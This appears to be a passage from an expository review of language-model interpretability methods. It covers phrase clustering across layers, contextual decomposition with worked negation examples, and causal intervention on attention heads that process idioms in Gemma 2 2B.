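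A recurrent network with 88.5% accuracy moved information mostly between nearby words. It also classified the review correctly, but largely based on strongly negative words such as "bad".

This closely matches Guo's description, and it includes a change of sentiment that no attention heat map could show. The larger cluster is also a constituent, a complete verb phrase, but "contest received" is not because it leaves out "the".

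But the growth is partly built into the method. At each layer, the tool starts from the clusters of the layer below and merges them, joining only adjacent words. If a network mixed all its words a little more at every layer, regardless of grammar, the lists for three words would start as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and drift towards (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The tool would then report longer and longer phrases until the whole text was one cluster. Running it on an untrained network, or on shuffled sentences, would show how much of the growth occurs without training or normal word order.

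The evidence also includes case studies in which experts explored a few examples. In one, an expert noticed that BERT treated "dvd" as a negative word because it occurred in 39 negative training examples and only 14 positive ones. After the expert removed "dvd" and another misleading word, corrected two labels and retrained the network, it correctly classified eight examples it had previously got wrong. This result supports the tool's findings about single words, but Li and colleagues describe no similar test of the phrases.

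### Scoring a phrase by its effect on the output

Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced for LSTMs in 2018, gives a score to a whole phrase. Yu and Ettinger mention it among methods for analysing how words interact inside a network. At every step, it splits the network's running state into a part that comes only from the chosen phrase and a part that involves anything else:

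$$h = h_{\text{phrase}} + h_{\text{rest}}$$

When the network multiplies two quantities, the product of their phrase parts counts toward the phrase, and any product involving another word counts toward the rest. The output layer then converts $h_{\text{phrase}}$ into the phrase's score.

Two invented classifiers show why this is useful for negation. Let $g$ be the sentiment of a word, +2 for "good" and −3 for "terrible", and let $n$ be 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise. The first classifier adds, with a score of $g - 3n$. The second lets the words interact, with a score of $g - 1.5\,n\,g$. The last column is the phrase's score minus the scores of its two words:

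| Classifier | Phrase | "not" | Other word | Whole phrase | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | not good | −3 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Interacting | not good | 0 | +2 | −1 | −3 |
| Adding | not terrible | −3 | −3 | −6 | 0 |
| Interacting | not terrible | 0 | −3 | +1.5 | +4.5 |

Both classifiers give "not good" a score of −1, and erasing "not" raises it to +2 in both. The decomposition distinguishes the classifiers because, in the second one, the product $n\,g$ counts towards the phrase "not good" but not towards either word alone.

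Hierarchical versions of the method build a tree of scored phrases by starting with single words and repeatedly joining neighbouring groups that have a strong joint effect. Suppose "very" scores 0 and "very good" scores +3 in the interacting classifier. "Very" and "good" then have an interaction of +1, while "not" and "very" have none, so the method joins "very good" first. Adding "not" changes the score to 3 − 1.5 × 3 = −1.5. The result is the treebank's tree for "not very good", with a sentiment at each level.

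This comes closer than any attention heat map to testing whether the output depends on phrases as units. Comparing the joined groups with a treebank would also test whether they are constituents. That comparison would again need trivial trees as a baseline, because the procedure always ends with the whole sentence as one group.

The main difficulty is that real networks don't split so neatly. An LSTM applies functions such as tanh to sums of phrase and non-phrase parts, and tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. Contextual decomposition divides the result by averaging over the orders in which the parts could have been added. For two parts $a$ and $b$, the share of $a$ is

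$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tanh(a) + \tanh(a+b) - \tanh(b)\big]$$

This is a reasonable rule, but other rules would give different scores. The share of $a$ also depends on $b$, so a phrase's score can change with the words around it.

### Heads that respond to idioms

Idioms are useful because a network that treats "kicked the bucket" as a unit has to produce a meaning that the individual words don't supply. In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) looked for the attention heads involved in processing idioms in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Gomes intervened on the heads instead of relying on their heat maps.

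Gomes first compared the model's vector at the end of "That was a piece of cake" with its vector at the end of "That was easy". By layer 4 (counting from 0), the cosine between them was about 0.6. For altered versions such as "a slice of cake", it stayed below about 0.45, so the idiom's vector apparently reflected its figurative meaning by layer 4.

Gomes next ran the model on the idiom, replacing the internal signals in one connection at a time with those from an altered version. A connection counted as part of the idiom's circuit if the swap changed the similarity to the "easy" sentence by more than a small threshold.

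The same few heads kept appearing across eight idioms. One head in layer 2 mattered for six of them, and swapping its signals lowered the similarity by 0.09 to 0.20. Almost all of the exchange between words took place in layers 0 to 2, and nearly all of it at the idiom's last word. So in "piece of cake", the model combined information from the earlier words at "cake", rather than first building "piece of" and then extending it.

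This is good causal evidence that some heads help the model treat a group of words as a unit. It doesn't show composition in the usual sense, because the meaning of an idiom isn't built from its parts. It also doesn't support the idea that phrases lengthen from layer to layer.

The heads may not be specialised for idioms either. In the layer 2 head, the match between "bucket" and "kicked" had a strength of 72. The average for "buckets" and "pail" was 66, although "kicked the pail" is not an idiom. Testing ordinary phrases, such as "kicked the ball", would show whether the head simply links verbs to their objects.

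Gomes also measured success by similarity inside the model rather than by the text it generated. Gomes acknowledges that choosing the thresholds involved some judgement. Eight idioms in one model are a small sample, but Gomes notes that Oh and colleagues found similar heads in Llama 3.2 1B with a different method.

Recognising a fixed expression may not require much knowledge of the order of its parts. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) gave language models scrambled expressions that have only one conventional order. The models often explained the meaning correctly but failed to restore the order. Gomes replaced words in the idioms but never reordered them, so it is unclear whether the heads respond to "kicked the bucket" as a phrase or to "kicked" and "bucket" appearing close together.
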